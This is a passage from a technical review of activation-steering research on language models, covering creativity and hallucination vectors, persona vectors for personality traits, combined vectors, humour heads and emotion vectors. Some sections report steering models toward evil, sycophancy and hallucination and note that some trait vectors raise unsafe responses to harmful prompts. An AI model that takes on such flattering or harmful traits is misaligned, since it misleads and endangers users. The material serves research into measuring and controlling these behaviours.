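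One explanation is that the vector captured a preference for unusual words. It came from bare lists of nouns, and it worked best when added in the last 30% of the layers, close to where the model chooses the next token. Steering made the answers more varied. The share of words on the association test that came from a model's ten most frequent words fell from 25.5% to 18.9%, and its suggested uses for objects became less alike. Raters did not consistently find the steered answers more original. They seem to have rated only answers steered with the word-list vector, so a vector built from general prompts might still transfer better, despite its lower score on the association test.

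The weight changes made the suggested uses less useful, which is unsurprising because originality and usefulness were already negatively correlated in the unsteered answers (−0.49). MMLU accuracy fell by 3.13 points on average. When the researchers excluded weights that mattered for MMLU questions, accuracy fell by another 0.71 points. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are entangled in the weights. General damage to the model could also explain the loss of accuracy, and scaling the same number of randomly chosen weights would help rule that out.

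### Surprising stories and wrong answers

Earlier work had already considered a link between creativity and hallucination. *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) asked whether hallucinations can contain creativity and called for more research. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) sorted models' answers at each layer into creative and hallucinated ones, and found a broadly consistent trade-off between being creative and avoiding hallucination. But creativity and hallucination can rise and fall together without depending on the same computations.

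In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested this by intervening in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To build a creativity vector, they used 50 sets of three cue words, such as petrol, diesel and pump. The model wrote two stories for each set. The creative prompt asked for a novel story and ruled out the obvious one, in this case a visit to a petrol station. The standard prompt asked for a simple, coherent story containing the same words. The researchers averaged the activations over each story and took the difference between the means for the creative and standard stories.

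The researchers chose the layer where steering had the largest and most consistent effect on surprise, which was layer 16 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama. Surprise measures how much the meaning shifts from each sentence of a story to the next. They also checked whether 50 sets of words were enough to build the vector. A vector built from 40 of them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the full vector. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two vectors share most of their data and even pure noise would give about 0.89. The result with only five sets is more convincing, with a similarity of 0.48 to 0.54 compared with about 0.32 for noise.

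They then added the vector while the models wrote stories and while they answered TriviaQA questions. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, apart from minor formatting differences.

| Coefficient | Llama, TriviaQA accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, TriviaQA accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
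| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering toward creativity lowered accuracy in both models, and steering away from it raised accuracy. The gain is more interesting because almost any strong intervention can make a model worse at trivia, but few improve its accuracy.

Subtracting the vector lowered surprise by about a quarter, but adding it raised surprise by only 12% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. At a coefficient of +1, Qwen lost 7.5 points of accuracy and its stories were no more surprising than before. At least part of the accuracy loss from adding the vector therefore looks like ordinary damage from steering.

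The test may also have been smaller than the 2,000 questions the paper gives for its factual tests. Every Llama accuracy is consistent with a whole number of correct answers out of 225, and every Qwen accuracy with a whole number out of 400. If Llama answered only 225 questions, its four-point gain is nine more correct answers, and the steady trend across all the coefficients is better evidence than any single figure.

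The vector also changed scores on two other creativity tests, the Divergent Association Task and a test of unusual uses for objects. Subtracting it lowered both models' scores on both tests. Adding it raised three of the four scores, including Llama's score for unusual uses, which rose from 19.29 to 28.57. Schapiro and colleagues found no reliable transfer to unusual uses, but they built their vector from word lists and had human raters judge the answers, whereas Glazer and colleagues built theirs from whole stories and followed an existing benchmark's scoring procedure.

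### Removing single components

In the second experiment, Glazer and colleagues looked for individual parts of the model that support both creativity and hallucination. They considered every attention head and every quarter of each MLP, for a total of 1,152 components in Llama and 896 in Qwen. They disabled one component at a time by replacing its output with its average output over many texts. This keeps the component's typical contribution and removes only its response to the current text.

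They measured how much disabling each component lowered creativity on two story benchmarks. One uses the surprise score, and the other has GPT-4 judge stories written under many constraints. They combined the two rankings and kept the ten components with the largest effects. Then they disabled each of the ten while the model answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and compared the results with those from 200 randomly chosen components.

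Disabling several of the ten components raised accuracy by far more than disabling random components did. The models' perplexity on Wikipedia text (6.501 to 6.512 in Qwen) and the length of their answers hardly changed. With one attention head disabled, Llama correctly placed the solar system's largest volcano on Mars instead of Venus. With a different head disabled, it correctly identified a singer as Nellie Melba instead of answering "Emma Calvé, a French soprano".

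This is reasonably strong evidence that some components help with surprising stories and hurt factual recall. But the paper gives results only for the components that beat the random ones, so the rest of the ten may have had no effect or lowered accuracy. Random components are also a weak comparison, because most of them probably do little for writing of any kind. A stricter test would disable components that matter for some other quality of a story, such as tone or grammar. If that also improved trivia answers, the link would not be specific to creativity.

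### Is the shared part creativity?

To compare the two behaviours directly, Glazer and colleagues built a hallucination vector from 500 TriviaQA questions. It is the average activation on wrong answers minus the average on correct ones. Its cosine similarity with the creativity vector was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama.

They checked this against a vector for positive and negative sentiment in film reviews, which should have been unrelated to the creativity and hallucination vectors. In Llama it nearly was, with similarities of −0.07 and −0.13 respectively. In Qwen the similarities were −0.46 and −0.39, far from the roughly 0.02 expected of random directions. Vectors for apparently unrelated attributes can therefore overlap a good deal in Qwen, so a high similarity there is less remarkable.

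Sentiment itself does not explain the link. If a is the similarity between creativity and hallucination, and b and c are their similarities to sentiment, then removing the sentiment direction from both vectors leaves a similarity of

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

For Qwen this gives 0.69, only slightly below the original 0.74. But some other property could still account for the overlap.

The creativity and hallucination vectors may well share a component for how unusual the content is. The creative prompts told the model to avoid the obvious story, so the creativity vector probably includes a push away from obvious choices. The hallucination vector comes from comparing different questions, and those that a model gets wrong tend to be harder and involve more obscure names. Suppose that activations encode three things: how unusual the content is, whether it is a story, and whether it is false.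 If the creativity vector were (2, 1, 0) and the hallucination vector (2, 0, 1), their cosine similarity would be 0.8, even though they share only the unusualness component.

A push toward unusual outputs would also explain the steering results, since it would make stories more surprising and trivia answers worse. The correct answer to a trivia question is often the model's most likely one. The two behaviours would still share a mechanism, but a more ordinary one than a common source of invention. Building the hallucination vector from right and wrong answers to the same question would remove the differences in difficulty, much as Aamir and Bin Adil did in their study of pushback.

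The experiments also cover only one meaning of hallucination. The prompt asked for a single word or phrase, so the models could not elaborate on a false premise, and the scoring gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Errors such as placing the largest volcano on Venus involve little creativity. Applying the creativity vector to questions about book tacos or nonexistent novels would test the link with invention more directly. Both models have seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may separate fact from fiction more clearly.

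### Less hallucination without less creativity

Glazer and colleagues describe the trade-off as a structural property of how these models represent and generate text. An earlier experiment suggests that it depends on how one tries to reduce hallucination. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, applied three existing methods to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters:

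- **Chain of Verification:** the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
- **DoLa:** the software subtracts an early layer's token scores from the final layer's, which favours tokens that the model settles on late.
- **Retrieval:** the software adds relevant documents to the prompt.

DoLa, Chain of Verification and retrieval were all expected to reduce creativity, but only DoLa did. It lowered divergent creativity by up to about 2.5% in most programming tests and by 2% to 8% in story writing. Chain of Verification raised divergent creativity in most models, by 5% to 8% for the two Llama models that wrote stories and by as much as 12.5% for the smallest Llama on programming. Retrieval made little difference. Convergent creativity, which requires a solution to work and satisfy the constraints, hardly changed with any of the three methods.

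DoLa acts on the model's internal predictions, and its result is consistent with a trade-off inside the model. Chain of Verification does not change those internals and separates generating ideas from checking them, so a trade-off within a single pass through the model need not limit it. However, Banerjee and colleagues did not measure hallucination in these runs, so their results do not show whether Chain of Verification reduced it. Their measures of divergent creativity are also lenient. For programs, they count techniques that no human solution used, even if the program does not work. For stories, they count unique short word sequences.

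The studies also locate creativity in different parts of the model. Banerjee and colleagues trained probes to predict creative programs and found the strongest signal in early layers. Glazer and colleagues steered the middle layers, and most of the effect of Schapiro and colleagues' weight changes came from later layers. Unusual programs, surprising plots and unrelated nouns may depend on different computations, in which case a single creativity vector would not capture all of them.

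Banerjee and colleagues then modified DoLa to favour the predictions of the five layers most associated with creativity and penalise those of the five least associated. This raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent creativity. Probes trained on Llama's programs did not help Qwen-Coder, which needed probes trained on its own. Producing working programs does not establish that a model's factual claims are correct, however. Running the modified method on TriviaQA would test whether it avoids the loss of accuracy that came with Glazer and colleagues' vector.

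## Trait vectors made from a written description

Most of the vectors described so far began with someone collecting suitable examples, such as toxic sentences or surprising stories. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this step. A researcher writes a short description of a trait, and language models produce and check the examples. They call the resulting trait vector a persona vector. Other groups have since applied the method to dozens of traits and tried adding the vectors together to build whole personalities.

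### From a description to a vector

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the method to build vectors for ten personality traits in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. A language model used the description of each trait to write five pairs of opposed system prompts, forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and instructions for a judge that scores the trait from 0 to 100. For the trait "consistent", one prompt told Qwen to prefer traditional and established methods, and its opposite told it to prefer unconventional ones. Qwen answered half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the other half served as a test set.

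*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the judge then filters the answers. An answer written under the trait prompt is kept only if it scores at least 50 for the trait, and one written under the other prompt only if it scores below 50. Answers from either prompt also need a coherence score of at least 50. At every layer, the software averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer and takes the difference in means between the two groups, so one description yields one vector per layer.

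Researchers still have to find the best layer by steering at several layers and comparing the results. With a coefficient of 1, the average score across Feng and colleagues' ten traits was 71.4 at layer 20, but between 50.5 and 56.9 at layers 5, 10, 15 and 25.

The filter removes answers in which the model ignored its prompt, but it can't make the description more precise. The sycophancy rubric covers excessive agreement, praise and validation, although Vennemeyer and colleagues found that agreement and praise have different directions. In Angell and colleagues' version, the opposing prompt is just an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the vector may include the difference between playing a character and not playing one. Using two opposed characters, as in the "consistent" example, should cancel more of that difference. The coherence threshold is also low, since the rubric describes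 an answer that scores 50 as confused or rambling.

### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. Evil here means actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. The snapshots had not learned to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do, for example with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

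On new texts of this kind, the evil vector raised the judge's score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. The standard deviation of the gain across answers was 26.5, so a minority of answers probably changed a lot while most barely changed. The vector also raised the score by 21.5 points in dialogues and 6.7 in stories, which suggests that it captured more than the format of its training examples.

Working vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Humour was the exception and had barely emerged by then. Later preference training weakened but did not remove the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. Most of these results held in a second model, Apertus 8B,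 but evil vectors taken before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

Angell and colleagues put the sycophancy and hallucination vectors to a different use, estimating how often an unsteered model misbehaves. They sampled answers from a steered model, which misbehaves more often, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the steered model

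If the original model would write a sycophantic answer with probability 0.0001 and the steered model would write it with probability 0.02, that answer counts as 0.005 of an answer. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 questions for each trait. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. For any given number of samples, the weighted estimates were at least as accurate as those from ordinary sampling, and their advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits.

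This is indirect evidence that the vectors bring out answers the model could have given anyway, because the weighting works poorly if the original model would almost never write the steered answers. But the researchers tuned the steering to keep the steered model close to the original, so the result is only weak evidence about stronger steering. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that answers were judged less coherent as steering with an altruism vector became stronger.

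### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general style and personality, talking to therapy patients, teaching young children and carrying out tasks as an agent. The researchers raised the steering coefficient from 0 to 2.5 and sorted the traits by their unsteered score and by how much steering raised that score, averaged over layers.

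| Label | Unsteered score | Gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3 8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | below 70 | 10 or less | 1 | 5 |

The standard extraction failed for evil, the remaining trait in gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy and hallucination were steerable in both models. Hallucination was among the five traits that gained most in Qwen, as was sycophancy in gpt-oss. Exaggerated language gained most in both. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models and hardly changed.

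Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mainly brings out behaviour that departs from what a model was trained toward. In the therapy group, a psychologist who hadn't seen the results rated seven of the 17 traits as desirable, and those seven included all six traits that were natural in both models. But part of the pattern is a ceiling effect, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most five points. The unsteered score alone predicted the label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss.

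The labels also don't reflect coherence, so a trait can count as steerable even if steering makes the answers less coherent. The study didn't compare the trait vectors with random vectors, and gpt-oss-20b judged all the answers, including its own.

### Steering the Big Five

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues built a vector for each end of each dimension. The table gives the judge's scores for seven of these ten vectors.

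| Trait | Coefficient −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
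| Calm (low neuroticism) | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

The traits "dependable" and "calm" would count as natural under Zeng and colleagues' definition, because their scores start high and positive steering does not raise them. But a coefficient of −1 lowered the calm score by more than 41 points and the dependable score by almost 25. Zeng and colleagues tried only positive coefficients, so some of the traits they call natural may be easy to reduce with negative ones.

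Feng and colleagues attribute the small effect on self-interest to safety training. That explanation is incomplete, because the same method worked well on low agreeableness in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is also safety-trained. The steered model scored 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each dimension. The small effect may be specific to Qwen, or to a vector built from a description of self-interest instead of hostility.

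PersonalityBench adds the scores for the two ends of each dimension, for a maximum of 10. Steering with the vectors averaged 9.60, almost the same as finetuning (9.61). A prompt containing a model-written description of the trait reached 9.43, and a prompt with a single adjective reached 8.39. As in several earlier comparisons, steering had a clear advantage over a crude prompt but only a narrow one over a good prompt.

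These scores depend on model judges, but three human experts largely agreed with the judge used for the table. Their ratings of 200 steered and unsteered answers correlated with the judge's at 0.91 on average.

### Questionnaires and free behaviour

A model that describes itself as outgoing may not behave that way. Researchers can test how a model describes itself with a personality questionnaire, and how it behaves by giving it a situation to respond to.

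*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) tested steering by making the model choose between extraverted and introverted statements about itself. As the steering coefficient increased, the model moved steadily from one kind of statement to the other. The vectors came from a regression on activations averaged over the prompt. Vectors from the prompt's last token did not steer reliably. When the system prompt described a character, steering had no effect, and the model chose statements that fitted the character at every coefficient tested.

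Feng and colleagues tested the vectors on described situations instead of asking the model about itself, because earlier work had found that models' self-descriptions often differ from what they do. They had GPT-4o turn each of the 44 statements in the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, into a situation, then scored the steered model's responses. For most vectors, the scores rose almost in a straight line with the coefficient. This is evidence about behaviour, at least in short written scenarios, but it doesn't show whether the vectors would change the model's answers to the original questionnaire.

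*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares self-description and behaviour more directly. It uses two questionnaires alongside tasks in which the model takes risks. The first is the Big Five Inventory, which never mentions risk, so the study combines its scores using the profile of people who take more risks:

risk score = extraversion + openness − neuroticism − agreeableness − conscientiousness

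The second, DOSPERT, contains direct questions about risk, and its gambling items resemble the tasks. If a vector changed only the DOSPERT answers, the cause might therefore be similar wording rather than a broader self-image.

A model's description of itself can differ from its behaviour, so a change in its questionnaire scores is only weak evidence that its behaviour has changed. The clearest test is to apply one vector and measure both the scores and the behaviour at each coefficient.

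### Does moving one trait move others?

Some of Feng and colleagues' trait vectors overlap substantially, although the researchers describe them as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles). The cosine similarity is 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and 0.60 between nervous and careless, whereas unrelated directions in this model would have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers suggest that the overlaps reflect associations in the training text, where calm people are often reliable too.

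The effects on behaviour were smaller than these overlaps suggest. With a coefficient of 2, the nervous vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. With a coefficient of 1, it raised carelessness by only 7.7 points, while the careless vector raised it by 81. If the vectors were equally long and the effect were proportional to the overlap, the nervous vector would have raised carelessness by about 49 points. Raj's finding that the angle between two vectors barely predicts the size of the spillover seems to hold for personality too.

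In another test, the researchers kept the outgoing vector's coefficient at 1 and varied the compassionate vector's from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. They take this as proof that the traits are causally independent, but it shows independence for only one pair. Combining outgoing with careless, or calm with dependable, would be a harder test.

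Steering a trait can also affect safety. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of harmful prompts from AdvBench. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8% and the careless vector to 29.1%, while the consistent vector lowered it to 20.5% and the nervous vector to 21.1%. These changes are modest, but a developer who wanted a more inventive assistant would probably not expect it to give more unsafe responses.

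### Adding two vectors

To give a model two traits at once, researchers usually add the two vectors. This is simple when they are at right angles. When they overlap, each one also pushes along the other. Suppose the outgoing vector is (1, 0) and the careless vector is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one and their cosine similarity is 0.6, close to the value Feng and colleagues measured. The sum is

(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

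The sum, (1.6, 0.8), gives a push of 1.6 along the outgoing direction and 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6 along the careless direction. Both pushes are 60% stronger than intended, and multiplying the sum by 0.625 would correct them. If the careless vector were (−0.6, 0.8) instead, the sum would be (0.4, 0.8), and the push along each direction would be only 0.4.

Another option is to remove the overlap first. Taking the outgoing part out of (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), which no longer pushes toward outgoing but pushes only 0.64 toward careless. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that its Big Five directions overlapped, for example between agreeableness and openness, and that forcing them all to right angles also made steering substantially weaker. The paper suggests that the shared part helps the model write coherently, so removing it pushes activations outside their usual range.

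In Feng and colleagues' test, adding two trait vectors together preserved nearly all of each one's effect. The inventive vector alone gave an inventiveness score of 88.4, and the nervous vector alone gave a nervousness score of 45.6. With both, the scores were 87.9 and 44.8. The vectors also had a side effect on carelessness, raising it from 2.8 by 0.7 and 7.7 points separately, and together they raised it to 11.2, exactly the sum of the two increases added to the baseline. But these two vectors hardly overlap, and the coefficients were only 1.

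Zeng and colleagues ran a much broader test, steering Qwen3 8B with every pair of their 19 general traits, each at a coefficient of 2.5. They counted a combination as successful if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone.

| Traits in the pair | Pairs | Both traits held up | Only one held up | Both fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
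| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only 64 of the 171 pairs succeeded, and among pairs of steerable traits, 29% did. Some failures make sense given the trait descriptions, since a reply can't easily be both apathetic and charismatic. Others may have occurred because the combined push was too strong. Adding two equally long vectors at right angles gives a vector 41% longer than either, so the combined push was often stronger than any the researchers had tried with a single trait. Repeating the test with smaller coefficients would show how many pairs really conflict.

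### Changing the mixture during a conversation

Feng and colleagues also let the model change the mixture before each reply. It reads the conversation and chooses a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each of the five dimensions. The software drops coefficients with an absolute value of 0.5 or less, adds up the remaining weighted vectors and steers the reply with the total. In one scenario, the model plays an overworked food-truck owner who is invited to join a trade association. The unsteered model accepts politely and mentions being busy, while the steered one answers "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about the generator.

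On 800 such scenarios, a judge preferred the steered replies in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. When judged on how informative they were, the steered replies won only 48% to 61% of the time. Unlike the unsteered model, the steered model also had an extra step in which it analysed the situation. Giving the chosen traits to the model as a written instruction would show how much the vectors themselves contributed.

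Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell only from 71% to 70%. The model set its steering coefficients near zero for these questions, which shows that it can leave steering off when personality is irrelevant. The result therefore doesn't show whether strong steering harms general ability.

### Merging personas for creativity

Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, averaged vectors instead of adding them:

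v_merged = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Their vectors represented characters such as a creative professional and an environmentalist, so they are closer to role vectors than to single-trait vectors. They wanted one model to produce the variety of a discussion between several models. They added the merged vector at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2 and tested it on four creativity tasks, including listing unusual uses for objects and finding similarities between two things.

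GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for originality from 1 to 5. On Qwen2.5 7B, merging raised the score from 4.03 to 4.71 on the unusual uses task and from 2.50 to 4.36 on the similarities task. Prompting the model to take several roles at once raised the scores to only 4.07 and 3.08. Gemma 3 4B already scored at least 4.79 on every task without steering, so it had little room to improve.

Eleven volunteers also rated a small sample and gave the merged vector higher originality scores than a plain prompt on all four tasks (3.47 to 3.75, compared with 2.53 to 3.15). The merged vector also scored higher than a discussion between several models, but on three tasks the gap was 0.30 or less. With 132 ratings spread over three methods and four tasks, gaps of that size could easily be chance. The merged vector was clearly faster than the discussion, taking 19 seconds per question on Llama 3.1 8B compared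 with 513.

It is less clear whether combining perspectives caused the improvement. Originality rose as Pai and colleagues went from one vector to three, but adding up to four more brought no significant gain, and every mixture containing the creative professional scored highly. Averaging may explain part of this. When four vectors are averaged and applied with a coefficient of 2, the part unique to each vector is added at a strength of only 0.5, while any part shared by all four keeps the full strength of 2. A merged vector could therefore mostly steer the model toward a shared style, such as sounding like an enthusiastic expert.

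In one example, the merged vector does seem to combine the two traits. When the model was asked to redesign a hospital, it proposed community gardens under the environmentalist vector and a "Bioluminous Biome" of radiant forests and glowing orbs under the creative vector. Under the merged vector, it proposed "Fractal Forests", gardens growing inside glass domes. The merged vector also pushed activations less far along the creative direction than the creative vector did alone, yet the answers scored higher for originality, so the effect on the text was not a simple sum of the two vectors' effects.

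*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) builds a vector directly for each combination of Carl Jung's personality categories, then measures how much of that vector can be explained by the vectors for the separate categories. Doing the same for the pairs that failed in Qwen3 8B would show whether the model can't express both traits at once or whether adding their vectors caused the failure.

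## Humour and emotional tone

Steering studies usually measure humour by how playful the text sounds, which doesn't show that the jokes are funny. No published study seems to have had people rate how funny a steered model is. The evidence on emotional tone is better, because Diallo and colleagues had 190 people rate the emotions they perceived in steered text.

### What a humour score measures

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for humour and five other traits. They used GPT-4.1-mini to score each reply from 0 to 100 for playful, light-hearted or witty language, so a reply could score highly without being funny.

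A reply that makes little sense can still score high for humour. In one example, a system prompt told Qwen to be humorous and a user asked how to recycle household items. Without steering, the reply compared plastic bottles to old friends from kindergarten and scored 87.9 for humour and 78.3 for coherence. With a steering coefficient of 1.5, the humour score was almost the same (86.9), but coherence dropped to 10.7. At 2.5, much of the reply was the word "like" repeated, but the judge still gave it 55.9 for humour.

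Three people also checked the judge's humour scores by picking the more humorous reply in each of ten pairs of coherent replies. They agreed with the judge in 29 of 30 choices, but every pair matched a reply that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. The result shows that the judge can distinguish a playful reply from a plain one, which is much easier than distinguishing a good joke from a bad one.

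Researchers have tested funniness directly for methods other than steering. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 20 people rated captions from seven methods on a scale from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny). The best method averaged 3.54 on one dataset and 3.31 on another. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) finetuned a model on jokes and had people choose the funnier of two jokes in 60 comparisons, without knowing which model wrote which. Either design would work for steered jokes. The test should also count repeated jokes, since Ajayi and Mitra cite a finding that 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT came from 25 templates.

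### Finding three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues wanted to make steering less damaging by acting only on the parts of the model where a trait arises. They built trait vectors from contrasting system prompts for six traits: humorous, passionate (energetic and enthusiastic), loser (defeatist and resigned), evil, sycophantic and hallucinating.

They first looked for the layer where each vector forms by computing it before and after every attention step and MLP and comparing the results. In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, then abruptly after the attention step at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and changed little after that. When they steered the output of one attention step or MLP at a time, the trait scores rose substantially only at these attention layers, except for hallucination in Qwen, where the best layer was 19.

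They then ranked the heads within the layer. The output of an attention step is the sum of its heads' contributions, so its trait vector v is also the sum of one vector per head. The score of head i is

s_i = v_i · v

Suppose three heads contribute (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). They add up to v = (3, 1), and their scores are 9, 4 and −3. The first head contributes most to the trait, and the third reduces it.

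In both models, the same three heads in the chosen layer scored highly for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. For hallucination in Qwen, however, they steered three different heads in layer 19. They also switched off the high-scoring heads in several layers, one after another, while using a system prompt to elicit the trait. The trait scores fell sharply, but coherence and MMLU accuracy did not. Switching off random heads had no such effect.

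These heads may have a more general role than setting the style, which is to carry the system prompt's description of a character into the reply. That would explain why the same heads matter for such different traits. The prompts that asked for a trait began by naming it, as in "You are a Humorous assistant", while the opposing prompts began "You are a helpful assistant". In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, similar heads appeared in several layers, so three heads in one layer may not be enough to control a trait in those models.

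### Steering the heads or the residual stream

Izawa and colleagues compared places to steer by trying many coefficients at each one and recording trait strength and coherence. For every coherence level from 80 upwards, they took the highest trait score a method reached without falling below that level, then averaged these scores. A method therefore scores well only if it can strengthen the trait while keeping the text coherent.

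For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7. Steering the residual stream scored 17.8 when applied after the MLP, the usual place, and 29.6 when applied after the attention step. The table gives a more conservative version of this score for all six traits.

| Trait | Qwen, after MLP | Qwen, after attention | Qwen, three heads | Llama, after MLP | Llama, after attention | Llama, three heads |
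|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 10.7 | 12.4 | 40.8 | 5.5 | 20.1 | 47.1 |
| Passionate | 90.0 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 93.1 |
| Loser | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 20.5 | 23.2 |
| Sycophantic | 9.6 | 19.9 | 31.5 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 23.0 |
| Hallucinating | 26.0 | 42.8 | 59.8 | 27.3 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| Evil | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 6.1 |

Humour gained most from steering the attention heads. Coherent passionate language was easy to produce at every steering site, but coherent evil language was almost impossible. The comparison may somewhat favour the heads because it seems to use the layer chosen for them at every site. For Llama, that was layer 14, whereas earlier work had recommended layer 16 for the residual stream.

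Removing humour was easier than adding it. When a system prompt asked for humour and the researchers subtracted the vector, steering the heads scored the maximum of 100 in both models. Steering the residual stream after the attention step scored 97.4 in Qwen and 94.0 in Llama.

Ordinary residual-stream steering changed MMLU accuracy by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at coefficients that made the replies incoherent. Scores on other benchmarks were similarly insensitive to severe damage to the text in the toxicity experiments.

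### Irony and sarcasm

Irony depends on a gap between a sentence's literal meaning and what the writer means, whereas a playful tone can come from exclamation marks and puns. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) steered four models toward metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for figurative sentences and for plain image captions. The models then continued other plain captions, and a judge decided whether the result contained the intended figure of speech.

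In English, steering Qwen3 8B raised the share of continuations with a metaphor from 35.2% to 64.8% and the share with an idiom from 5.2% to 19.4%. Irony rose only from 0.2% to 2.8%, and sarcasm stayed at 0.4%. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese outputs, so it probably did not miss many sarcastic replies. Across all models and languages, steering produced a statistically clear increase in 88% of tests for metaphor but 38% of tests for sarcasm.

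The task may have made sarcasm especially hard, because a plain description of a picture offers little to mock. Steering the same models while they reply to a boastful or foolish message would be a fairer test. Still, the results suggest that steering that can produce a playful manner may not be able to produce humour that depends on context.

### How strongly people perceive a steered emotion

*Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, by Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, introduced the method used to make the emotion vectors that people rated. Diallo and colleagues applied it to an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B, using about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. Each vector is the average activation on comments with one emotion minus the average for the other categories, and they added it at every layer.

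The steered model answered 19 prompts, such as one asking for a fairy tale. Each participant read the answers to one prompt, steered toward each of six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They rated every answer from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility. Ten people rated the answers to each prompt.

The study reports effect sizes as partial eta squared:

η² = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

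If a factor accounts for 60 units of variation in the ratings and 40 units remain unexplained, the effect size is 0.6. By a common convention, anything above about 0.14 is large. The first two columns of numbers in the table are for texts steered toward the emotion in that row. The other three are effect sizes for ratings of that emotion across all the texts.

| Emotion | Rating, unsteered | Rating, strongest steering | Effect of target emotion | Effect of strength | Interaction |
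|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
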